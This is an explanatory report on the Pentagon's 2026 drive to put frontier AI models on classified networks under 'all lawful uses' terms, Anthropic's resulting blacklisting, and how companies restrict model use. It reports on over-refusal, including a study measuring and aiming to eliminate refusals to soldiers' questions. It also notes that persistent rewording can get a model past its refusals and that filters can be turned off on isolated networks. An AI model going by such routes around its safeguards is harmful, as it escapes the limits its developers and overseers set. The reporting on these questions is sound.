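# The Pentagon's push to put AI models on classified networks without company usage restrictions

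## What did the Pentagon ask AI companies for in February 2026?

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, was pressing leading American AI companies to put their models on its classified networks and to lift many of the rules they normally set for customers. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War. Within three weeks the push had led to a public break with Anthropic and a new agreement with its rival OpenAI. Litigation over the break was still going on in November.

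On 10 February, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told technology executives at a White House event that the military aimed to make AI models available on both unclassified and classified networks. Jeans and Seetharaman reported for Reuters the next day that the Pentagon wanted the tools for classified work "without many of the standard restrictions" that apply to ordinary customers. Pentagon officials thought American law should be the only limit on their use of commercial AI products.

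Reuters' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks, sources say* relies on anonymous sources, and some parts of the story are better supported than others. Two people "familiar with the matter" described Michael's remarks. An unnamed official confirmed the general direction, telling Reuters that the Pentagon was "moving to deploy frontier AI capabilities across all classification levels", but that quotation does not mention restrictions. The claim about restrictions appears in the story's first sentence, with no attribution beyond the "sources" in the headline. Reuters could not determine how or when the Pentagon planned to deploy chatbots on classified networks.

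In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin later listed as undisputed that the Pentagon had told Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to remove all of its usage restrictions and let the Pentagon and its contractors use its model "for all lawful uses". On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. So the demand Reuters reported was real and already several months old, and in Anthropic's case it covered all restrictions, not just "many".

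It is less clear which other companies the Pentagon was pressing in February. Jeans and Seetharaman named OpenAI and Anthropic as examples and mentioned Google and xAI only for earlier deals covering unclassified work. The Decoder's retelling, *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, named all four companies as targets and changed Reuters's "without many of the standard restrictions" to "without the usual usage restrictions". The longer list may well have been right, since Google and xAI later reached classified-network agreements, but Reuters had not reported it.

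### The models, the rules and the networks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and xAI, Elon Musk's company and now part of SpaceX, makes Grok. All of these are large language models, which Judge Gregory Katsas described in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) as algorithms "trained on massive datasets to identify patterns and associations in language". He added that Claude can carry out tasks without a user directing each step. According to Jeans and Seetharaman, military officials hoped to use the models to combine information and help shape decisions. The models also make mistakes and sometimes make up plausible claims, and AI researchers warned that such errors in classified work could kill people.

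The "restrictions" in the Reuters story cover two things. One is the usage policy, a company's written rules on what customers may do with its model. The other is the technical safeguards that stop or flag unwanted uses, some of which the company trains into the model itself. The difference matters for what the Pentagon was asking for because a new contract can change the usage policy but not the model's behavior. If the model itself declines a request, which engineers call a refusal, someone has to alter the model or supply a different one.

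There is some evidence that the Pentagon wanted both kinds of change. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) drew on a contract paper, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". On 6 February, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document agreeing to a version of that contract. Whether the signed version included the phrase is disputed. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase is in no active contract with the company. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the paper was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon had still asked for the wording.

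A classified network is a government computer network cut off from the public internet and approved for secret information. The military uses its unclassified networks mostly for administration, but a model on a classified network could help plan missions and choose targets for weapons. This is why the companies' rules became so contentious when the Pentagon proposed moving the custom tools to classified networks. The rules had caused little public argument while most of those tools were on unclassified ones.

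The request therefore meant different things to different companies. In February 2026 Anthropic was the only one whose model was available in classified settings. The government used the model through other contractors' products but was still bound by Anthropic's usage policy, and the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to change those terms. OpenAI had agreed that same week to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots in unclassified work, with fewer restrictions than usual. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that anything beyond the portal would require a new or modified agreement.

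### The July 2025 contracts

By February 2026, the Pentagon already had agreements with AI companies that it could seek to modify. On 14 July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows" in a variety of mission areas (CDAO, 2025), meaning software in which a model works through a chain of steps rather than only answering a question. Doug Matty, who headed the office, mentioned uses in warfighting, intelligence and ordinary business systems. The Pentagon did not specify which missions the program would support, according to Albon's *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025).

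The $200 million figure repeated in news reports is a limit on spending. The U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's daily list of awards, shows that officials committed $1,999,998 to each agreement at the outset, or about 1% of the ceiling. It has entries for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, apparently the entity through which xAI signed. A separate notice for OpenAI had the same figures. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* (2025), an entry in a commercial database of government contracts, still showed $2.0 million for Anthropic in mid-August 2025, but the committed sums may have been much larger a year after the awards.

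The sources also differ on how long the work would last. The Pentagon's notice estimated completion in July 2026, while HigherGov listed an end date of 14 July 2027. Anthropic called its award a two-year agreement, which fits the later date. Each of the four awards was a "prototype other transaction agreement", a type of contract that lets the Pentagon buy experimental work outside most ordinary procurement rules.

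For more than a year, the public knew little else about these contracts. In September 2026, The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. (The Intercept is separately suing OpenAI over copyright.) The pages cover the original agreements with all four companies and some later amendments, but the government blacked out large parts of them.

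The legible parts of the contracts resemble an ongoing consulting arrangement more than a software purchase. The companies were to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Each contract also provides for both sides to share information. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets based on its own uses of AI, briefings on its operational missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and to brief officials on how their newest models performed, how customers were using them and where the technology was heading. Google was also to hold classified and unclassified briefings on how adversaries use AI, and to run seminars on "responsible AI".

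Engineers and policy staff from all four companies were to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and decide what to do at each turn. The contracts also scheduled "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies would predict the dangers their next models might pose. The Pentagon wanted to avoid "strategic surprise", and a developer sees a new model months before anyone else does.

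Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected especially to this last item. She told The Intercept that the forecasts companies have published so far contain little evidence and focus mostly on risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She considers it a conflict of interest to ask a supplier to judge the hazards of its own product. Her objection is strong if the Pentagon relies on the forecasts alone. Whether it does is unclear from the published pages, though Judge Lin found that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers run their own tests on each new Claude model before approving it for operations.

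All four contracts have language about refining frontier models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies machine learning and military conflict at Cambridge, argued that companies which signed this in 2025 were poorly placed to speak of firm red lines on autonomous weapons in 2026. That may be too quick, because "autonomous systems" also covers cargo drones and mine-clearing robots, and the government withheld the descriptions that might narrow the term. Still, the award notices included the word "warfighting" from the start, so it is hard to believe that the companies first learned in February 2026 that the military had warlike uses in mind.

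### From prototype to classified network

The Pentagon expanded the contracts through amendments that added new items to buy, and it redacted the descriptions of those items before releasing the documents. Early in 2026 it sought to expand the agreements again to cover its classified networks. Michael described this expansion to executives at the White House. According to The Intercept, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out while negotiating these amendments.

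The dispute over restrictions began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" during talks about GenAI.mil, an unclassified system. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. From 4 December 2025, Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language on the issue. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" wording go into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

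By 10 February, a company that wanted to supply the classified networks could expect the Pentagon to require the same clause there. Reuters reported the two demands just as the Pentagon was combining them. The Pentagon had not yet said publicly what it would do to a company that accepted the work but refused the clause.

### Chronology

Hegseth later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. He did so under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so two courts heard the company's challenge and could reach different results. Most of the dates below come from Judge Lin's order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

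- 14 July 2025: The Pentagon announces prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
- 10 February: Michael tells executives that the military wants AI models on classified networks; Reuters reports it the next day.
- 24 February: Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".
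- 27 February: President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announces the designation, and OpenAI announces its own classified-network deal, the subject of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).
- 4 March: Anthropic receives formal notice of the designation, and on 9 March it sues in California and in Washington.
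- 26 March: The California court temporarily blocks one designation; on 8 April the appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other.
- 1 May: The Pentagon announces classified-network agreements with seven companies by the count of DW, or eight, including Oracle, by that of Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026).
- 27 August: Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
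- 31 August: ChatGPT and Grok join Gemini on GenAI.mil, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).
- 11 September: The Pentagon expects to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).
- 25 September: The appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one; Anthropic asks the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, a request still undecided at the time of Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), published on 20 November.

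## Which AI models were on which military networks in February 2026?

Of the four companies with Pentagon prototype contracts, only Anthropic was known to have a model in use on classified networks in mid-February 2026. Google's Gemini was running on GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work. The Pentagon had announced ChatGPT and Grok for the same portal but had not switched them on. Reuters went too far in describing Anthropic as the only AI company available in classified settings. The Army had a chatbot on a classified network by October 2024, and by February 2025 security officials had approved OpenAI's models for Secret and Top Secret work through Microsoft.

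### Classification levels, networks and Impact Levels

The US government sorts classified information into three main levels, which DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. Agencies also hold a great deal of unclassified material that they must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. Officials call this controlled unclassified information.

The Pentagon uses separate networks for information at different classification levels. NIPRNet ("nipper") carries unclassified traffic, including controlled unclassified information, and connects to the internet through guarded gateways. SIPRNet ("sipper") carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret.

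Much of the work on NIPRNet is office work. The U.S. Marine Corps told marines in *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* (2024), a service-wide message, that they could use an Air Force chatbot there for complex emails, policy documents and computer code. Some work on SIPRNet is just as ordinary. The Corps suggested using an Army chatbot that ran on both networks for award write-ups, report summaries and weekly situation reports.

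But staff also plan operations on classified networks. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a prototype meant to help draft plans and wargame alternative courses of action using classified information at several levels (Breaking Defense, 2025). Top Secret work is largely intelligence work. MeriTalk reported that when Google won approval to host Secret and Top Secret data, it gave pending cyber threats and geospatial data as examples of what such systems hold.

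A second scale applies when the Pentagon puts its data in a cloud, meaning computers that a provider runs on a customer's behalf. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the rules. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four Impact Levels, based on how sensitive the data are and how much harm a breach could do:

- IL2 covers public information and other unclassified data that need little protection. Users reach it over the ordinary internet.
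- IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, including data used in "direct support of military or contingency operations".
- IL5 covers controlled information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems.
- IL6 covers classified information up to Secret. Users reach it through SIPRNet or another approved private circuit.

The IL4 definition shows that "unclassified" does not always mean administrative. Some data that directly support a military operation are unclassified.

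DISA's scale stops at Secret, and the intelligence agencies offer their own approved clouds for anything higher. The Pentagon has still used the term "Impact Level 7", which Warren quoted in a letter about the May 2026 classified-network agreements. The term probably means Top Secret, but the 2025 guide doesn't define it.

### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

Someone who uses ChatGPT at home sends text over the internet to computers that OpenAI or its cloud provider runs. A classified network has no such connection, so a supplier has to install a copy of the model on computers inside it. DISA requires all of the equipment behind an IL6 service to be dedicated to that purpose and separate from the provider's other systems, but still expects the service to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one. A provider can offer an IL6 service only under a contract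 with the Pentagon or another federal department.

Security officials then have to approve it in two stages. Some part of the Pentagon must first sponsor the service. An accredited outside firm tests it against FedRAMP High, a demanding federal standard for cloud security, and against further controls for classified systems. DISA reviews the results with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees how contractors protect classified information. If the results are satisfactory, a DISA official grants a "provisional authorization".

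That makes the service eligible, but each office must accept the risk to its own data and issue an "authority to operate" before using it. Top Secret clouds go through a separate process under Intelligence Community Directive 503.

Users must also have clearance for the network and a reason to see the particular documents. Companies that support classified projects go through their own vetting. Anthropic went through 18 months of it before receiving a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the undisputed facts in the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

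The developer cannot directly update the model after installation. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" once the model was deployed. Anthropic also said that it could not manipulate Claude inside the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Newsday. By August the government no longer disputed in the California case that Anthropic lacked such access. The developer therefore has to deliver each new version separately, and the Pentagon and the cloud provider test it before they approve it. As a result, classified users can easily end up with an older model than the public has.

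Getting an AI model approved for a military network takes much longer than copying the software onto it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, the data-analysis company that hosts Claude on military networks, who said it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". But Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office on these networks "takes months and months and months".

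Microsoft confirmed in May 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4 was in its Top Secret cloud, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft's Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). Microsoft (2025) announced in January 2025 that Azure OpenAI Service, its product for running OpenAI's models, was authorized there. DISA approved the service for the Pentagon's unclassified levels, IL4 and IL5, in September 2024 and for its Secret level, IL6, in early February 2025, according to Phillips (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*. Even with established government clouds, Microsoft needed about five months to get from the unclassified levels to Secret.

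One service's approval of an AI tool does not bind the others. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT, the Air Force's chatbot, from its networks over cybersecurity and data governance concerns. Six months earlier, the Marine Corps had been telling its personnel to try the same tool. Air & Space Forces Magazine described military IT security as a "patchwork".

Engineers also have fewer tools on classified networks. "Working on a classified network is like working in a barren wasteland," said Moore of US Central Command, quoted by TechTarget. Central Command still got a language model onto SIPRNet between early January and February, so the process can move quickly when a command pushes for it.

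### Why another company often stands in between

Google has its own isolated cloud for classified work. Anthropic and OpenAI relied on other companies' clouds, which is easier under DISA's rules. A developer that installs its product in an already authorized cloud inherits that cloud's compliance with the security rules. Assessors still have to examine the product, but they do not have to reassess the data center and machines. However, the product can lose its authorization if the cloud loses its own. The company that holds the Pentagon contract is also responsible for all of its subcontractors.

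Companies that had already mastered the public sector's complex contracting rules also had an advantage in selling AI to it, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024).

Some of these intermediaries also keep secrets separate from the model. Intelligence agencies show people only what they need for their work, and a model trained on all of an agency's files could reveal any of them to anyone who asked. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), former CIA analyst Brian Raymond gives the example of an Iraq analyst who could ask for the real names of every American source in an Asian country. Raymond now runs Unstructured, which sells part of the solution, but the problem would exist without his company.

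The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation. The intermediary puts documents in a secure library and limits each user to the parts that match their clearance and job. When the Iraq analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software searches that analyst's library and sends the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Many systems then delete the exchange. The model never trains on the documents, and if the analyst asks about China, the software has no China files to search. German reported that, as of April 2026, GenAI.mil could not do this with outside databases of top-secret files.

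Anthropic's usage policy reached military users through these intermediaries too, because its platform partners had agreed to it.

### How Claude first got there

On 7 November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies. The models, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, ran inside Palantir's AI Platform, using Amazon SageMaker, in an IL6 environment that Palantir operated on Amazon's cloud. The companies said few others had IL6 accreditation. They had no military results to show yet, and their one detailed example was an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

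By March 2025 the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, again through partners' platforms. Anthropic built this set of models for national security customers. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business, later said under oath that the company had fine-tuned (further trained) its Claude Sonnet model to suit the classified environment, according to the summary in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*.

The public learned of Claude Gov in June 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* stated that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed the models, and that only people working in classified environments could use them. "Highest level" suggests Top Secret work but could just describe the agencies' importance. The partnership's 2024 announcement only supports use up to the Secret level.

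Claude was on Palantir's Secret-level system in November 2024 but did not get its own authorization for IL4 and IL5, the controlled but unclassified levels, until June 2025. Palantir's accreditation probably explains this unexpected order, since it let Claude into a classified system before Anthropic had gone through the government's ordinary cloud approvals itself.

### The position in mid-February 2026

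Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil. According to Joint Base San Antonio, the version there, Gemini for Government, could handle controlled unclassified information from the portal's launch in December 2025. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* that the Pentagon announced on 9 February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT, but gave no date, and that it had earlier promised Grok for "early 2026".

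| Company and model | Network level | Route | Status in mid-February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Classified, at least up to Secret (IL6) | Palantir's platform on Amazon's cloud and other contractors' products, under Anthropic's usage policy | Live |
| Google (Gemini) | Unclassified, including controlled information | GenAI.mil | Live since December 2025 |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Unclassified | GenAI.mil | Announced on 9 February, with no start date |
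| xAI (Grok) | Unclassified | GenAI.mil | Announced for "early 2026", not yet live |

In January 2026, Claude also looked likely to join the portal. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) listed Anthropic among the companies expected to follow Google soon. The talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon that broke down over "all lawful uses" were about GenAI.mil.

### Was Claude really the only one?

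Other accounts were more careful than Reuters's. Scientific American wrote in March that Claude had until recently been the only large language model "publicly known" to be operating in the Pentagon's classified environment. German called it "among the only" models with approval. Even Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states only that Claude was "reportedly" the one frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic had a strong reason to make the claim outright, but it could not see which other models were running on those systems.

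The claim is false if it covers all language models. In May 2023, a year and a half before the Palantir partnership, Scale AI (2023) announced that it was deploying a language model on a classified network for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. It called this the first such deployment. GovCon Wire reported that the company later got a five-year, $100 million agreement to put its tools on Pentagon networks up to Top Secret.

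The clearest counterexample is CamoGPT, the Army chatbot in the Marine Corps message. It was on SIPRNet, at IL6, in October 2024, shortly before Palantir announced that it had Claude. By August 2025 it had 75,000 users across its classified and unclassified versions, according to Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*. The small team behind it hosted publicly downloadable models from Meta, Google and Mistral rather than training its own, so it did not need those companies to install anything. In late January 2026 the Army said that it would keep CamoGPT, though mostly for research and testing. The Air Force was phasing out NIPRGPT, which the Marine Corps had listed only on the unclassified side.

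CamoGPT does not settle whether the "only one" claim holds for frontier models. The main difficulty for that claim is Microsoft's cloud. FedScoop reported that after the January 2025 authorization, agencies with top-secret work could use OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft. The IL6 approval followed within weeks. Phillips, a Microsoft vice president, also named Palantir as an early adopter of the service in both the Secret and Top Secret clouds. So OpenAI's models were available in classified settings through third parties, as Reuters said Claude was.

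Google also had approvals. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced that the company could host the Pentagon's Top Secret missions on its isolated cloud, and Google Cloud later announced IL6 authorization. Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini* reported that Gemini itself was cleared for Secret and Top Secret work on that cloud.

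Resellers make it even harder to tell which models were on which networks. Ask Sage gives government customers a choice of commercial models through one interface, and it advertised authorization at IL5, IL6 and Top Secret, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The Army built its Enterprise LLM Workspace on Ask Sage. In *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, an article the tool generated from prompts, the U.S. Army promised versions for SIPRNet and higher networks by the end of May 2025. By January 2026 the workspace offered more than 23 commercial models, but the Army did not tell DefenseScoop how many, if any, were on classified networks.

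Authorization to use a model doesn't show that anyone used it, however, and the evidence of actual use is much stronger for Claude. The California court treated the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov since March 2025 as undisputed. The evidence for OpenAI's and Google's models consists of approvals and company announcements, and the one early adopter that Phillips named for the classified clouds was a contractor. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Claude was the only frontier model publicly confirmed in use on the Pentagon's classified networks.

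The Pentagon's behavior fits that version, since it would have had less reason to press OpenAI about classified networks in February 2026 if it had already been getting what it wanted through Microsoft. The models in Microsoft's classified clouds may have been too old or come with terms the Pentagon disliked.

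## How does an AI company limit what its model is used for?

A company can limit the use of its AI model in seven main ways. It can publish rules for everyone, negotiate terms with one customer, train the model to refuse some requests, screen prompts and answers with separate software, monitor accounts, place its own staff with the users, and end the service. News reports about the Pentagon dispute tend to call all of these "usage restrictions", but several work only while the company can see what people ask. On an isolated classified network, the contract still binds the customer and the model is still trained to refuse some requests, but the company can no longer see the traffic or shut off an account.

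### The published rules

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers make a usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, legally binding by putting it into their terms of service or the model's copyright license. The company alone writes the policy and can change it.

All four companies with Pentagon prototype contracts have a usage policy. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024. The rules for Grok, which xAI now publishes under the name SpaceXSI (2026), took effect on 14 August 2026.

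| Company | Weapons | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans developing weapons, and developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" | Bans tracking people without their consent, including through data someone has already collected; names "battlefield management" as an example |
| OpenAI | Bans "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons | Bans monitoring or profiling people without their authorization, and real-time biometric identification in public places |
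| Google | Does not name weapons; bans content that facilitates violence | Bans content that tracks or monitors people without their consent |
| SpaceXSI | Bans developing biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction | Has no general ban; prohibits stalking, espionage and violations of privacy |

Anthropic's usage policy is the strictest on military work because it covers both weapons and the software around them. SpaceXSI's policy covers conventional weapons only indirectly, through a general ban on "critically harming" human life.

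OpenAI and Google once had broader bans. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI then rewrote the policy, keeping a ban on weapons but dropping the one on military use. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to pursue national security work that fit its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording left room to support military operations that didn't involve developing weapons.

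OpenAI's old ban on military use may not have achieved much. In 2023 the company would not say whether it would enforce the ban. Just after OpenAI rewrote the policy, The Intercept looked at custom chatbots on the company's platform and found signs that American military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI principles, which are commitments about its own conduct, but left its seven-week-old rules for customers unchanged. The old principles, as quoted by The Intercept, ruled out technologies meant mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". They also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025). The new version promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed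 out that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive attended Trump's inauguration.

### Terms for one customer

Most of these policies, read literally, would bar military use, so the companies make exceptions. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in December 2025, let the company tailor its rules for selected government bodies. Its one example was foreign intelligence analysis. The bans on designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. Before agreeing to an exception, Anthropic would consider the agency's legal powers, the independent oversight it faced, how well the model suited the task and how willing the agency was to keep talking to Anthropic. That willingness matters a good deal when the company cannot monitor how the model is used.

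Customers now need OpenAI's approval for any national security or intelligence use, and OpenAI can grant exceptions that apply to a single partner and purpose. OpenAI's undated *Principles for National Security Partnerships* rule out support for mass domestic surveillance and for systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human authorization, but targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed". An approved military customer may therefore be able to use OpenAI's models to help choose what to attack, even though ordinary customers are not allowed to use ChatGPT for anything to do with weapons.

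Neither party can change a negotiated term alone. The term still applies on an isolated network, but the company has difficulty finding out about a breach there.

Most of these terms are secret, so the published policies don't reliably show which limits apply to the Pentagon. Anthropic has said that the military uses Claude for operational planning and cyber operations, which are well beyond the one example on its exceptions page. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by thezvi, a commentator with some private sources, gives the best public description of Anthropic's 2025 contract. According to this account, the contract explicitly prohibited mass domestic surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that ends in a strike.

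### Refusals and filters

Late in a model's development, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. They show it such requests with suitable answers, or reward it for declining them. The resulting behavior is part of the model, so every copy has it, including one on a network the developer will never see. After delivery, the developer can normally change that behavior only by supplying a new version.

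*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models refuse soldiers' questions. US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. They aimed for questions that soldiers would realistically and often ask and that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers gave the questions to 31 general-purpose models, searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't", and had another model sort the answers that contained one.

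OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 95% of the questions and answered 4%. Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4 each refused 45% and avoided another 13% by changing the subject or staying vague. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 60%. A model's reasoning setting could matter as much as the company that made it. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42% when it answered directly and 83% when it reasoned first.

The veterans picked questions they expected to cause trouble, so these figures don't measure refusal rates for military work in general. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unhelpful. All the tested models also have newer successors. But every model got the same questions, so the large gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude is probably real. The gap also contradicts the companies' reputations in the Pentagon dispute, where Anthropic was the supplier officials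 found too restrictive.

A classifier is a separate program that checks the prompt, the answer or both and blocks forbidden content it detects. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned blank responses to 13% of the veterans' questions. FitzGerald and colleagues attributed these to such filters and counted them separately from refusals, because an operator can change or remove a filter much more easily than the model's own behavior. Anthropic already adjusts filters for some customers without retraining Claude, including security researchers, who can apply for this access through its Cyber Verification Program.

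When a model runs on the company's own servers, the company runs the classifiers and can update them as new kinds of misuse appear. On an isolated network, the classifiers are present only if someone installs them, and whoever runs the servers can in principle turn them off. OpenAI says, however, that it runs and updates its own classifiers in its classified cloud deployment.

### Monitoring, staff and the right to stop

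Classifiers and refusals deal with one exchange at a time, but monitoring can also catch a user who splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. Anthropic gives this job to its Safeguards Team, made up of policy experts, engineers and threat analysts, according to Digital Watch's *How Anthropic trains and tests Claude for safe use*. If the team suspects a violation, it can warn the user or slow down, limit, suspend or close the account.

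A company cannot monitor how its model is used on a network that it cannot see into. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI acknowledges in its principles that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in very sensitive settings. The principles call for government officials with the right access to oversee high-risk uses, with the help of audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them, so the customer's own government would do the monitoring.

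A company can regain some view of how its model is used by placing staff on site. These staff, whom contractors call forward-deployed engineers, need security clearances. An amended OpenAI contract dated 27 February 2026 allows the company's engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations. In the legible text that The Intercept describes, their job is to help government employees install and use the system, and they are likely to notice how people use it. The contract also has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it.

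It is unclear how much Anthropic's engineers could see of Claude's use on classified networks. The commentator thezvi writes that they could monitor queries, but doesn't know whether the contract guaranteed this or the Pentagon just allowed it. Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into Claude after deployment. Both accounts may be true if cleared engineers could look at queries inside a military facility but the company had no access from outside. If they conflict, the court filing deserves more weight than thezvi's unnamed sources, even though Anthropic had a legal interest in appearing powerless.

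A company can easily end the service when the model runs on the company's own computers. On a classified network, the company can end the contract, which may oblige the customer to stop using the model, but someone with access to the network has to switch the model off.

A company that cannot change the installed copy of its model still decides how the next version behaves and whether to deliver it. This gives the company a good deal of influence because models change so fast. At a hearing in May 2026, Judge Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one everyone knew the military would need three months later. The later one, he said, would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

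### One request, on two networks

Suppose that someone describes twelve buildings to a model and asks it to rank them as possible targets for an airstrike.

Users of the public version of ChatGPT accept rules against using it for weapons or for unapproved national security work. The rules alone do not stop anyone from typing a prohibited request, but a classifier may block it, and if it gets through, the model will probably decline. When The Intercept asked the consumer version for help prioritizing targets for drone strikes, ChatGPT answered that it could not "provide a prioritization scheme" for them. A persistent user may find wording that gets the model to comply, but a classifier can still block the answer. The attempts also leave a record on OpenAI's servers, and the company can close the account. OpenAI applies these limits without negotiating terms with the user or having an engineer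 present.

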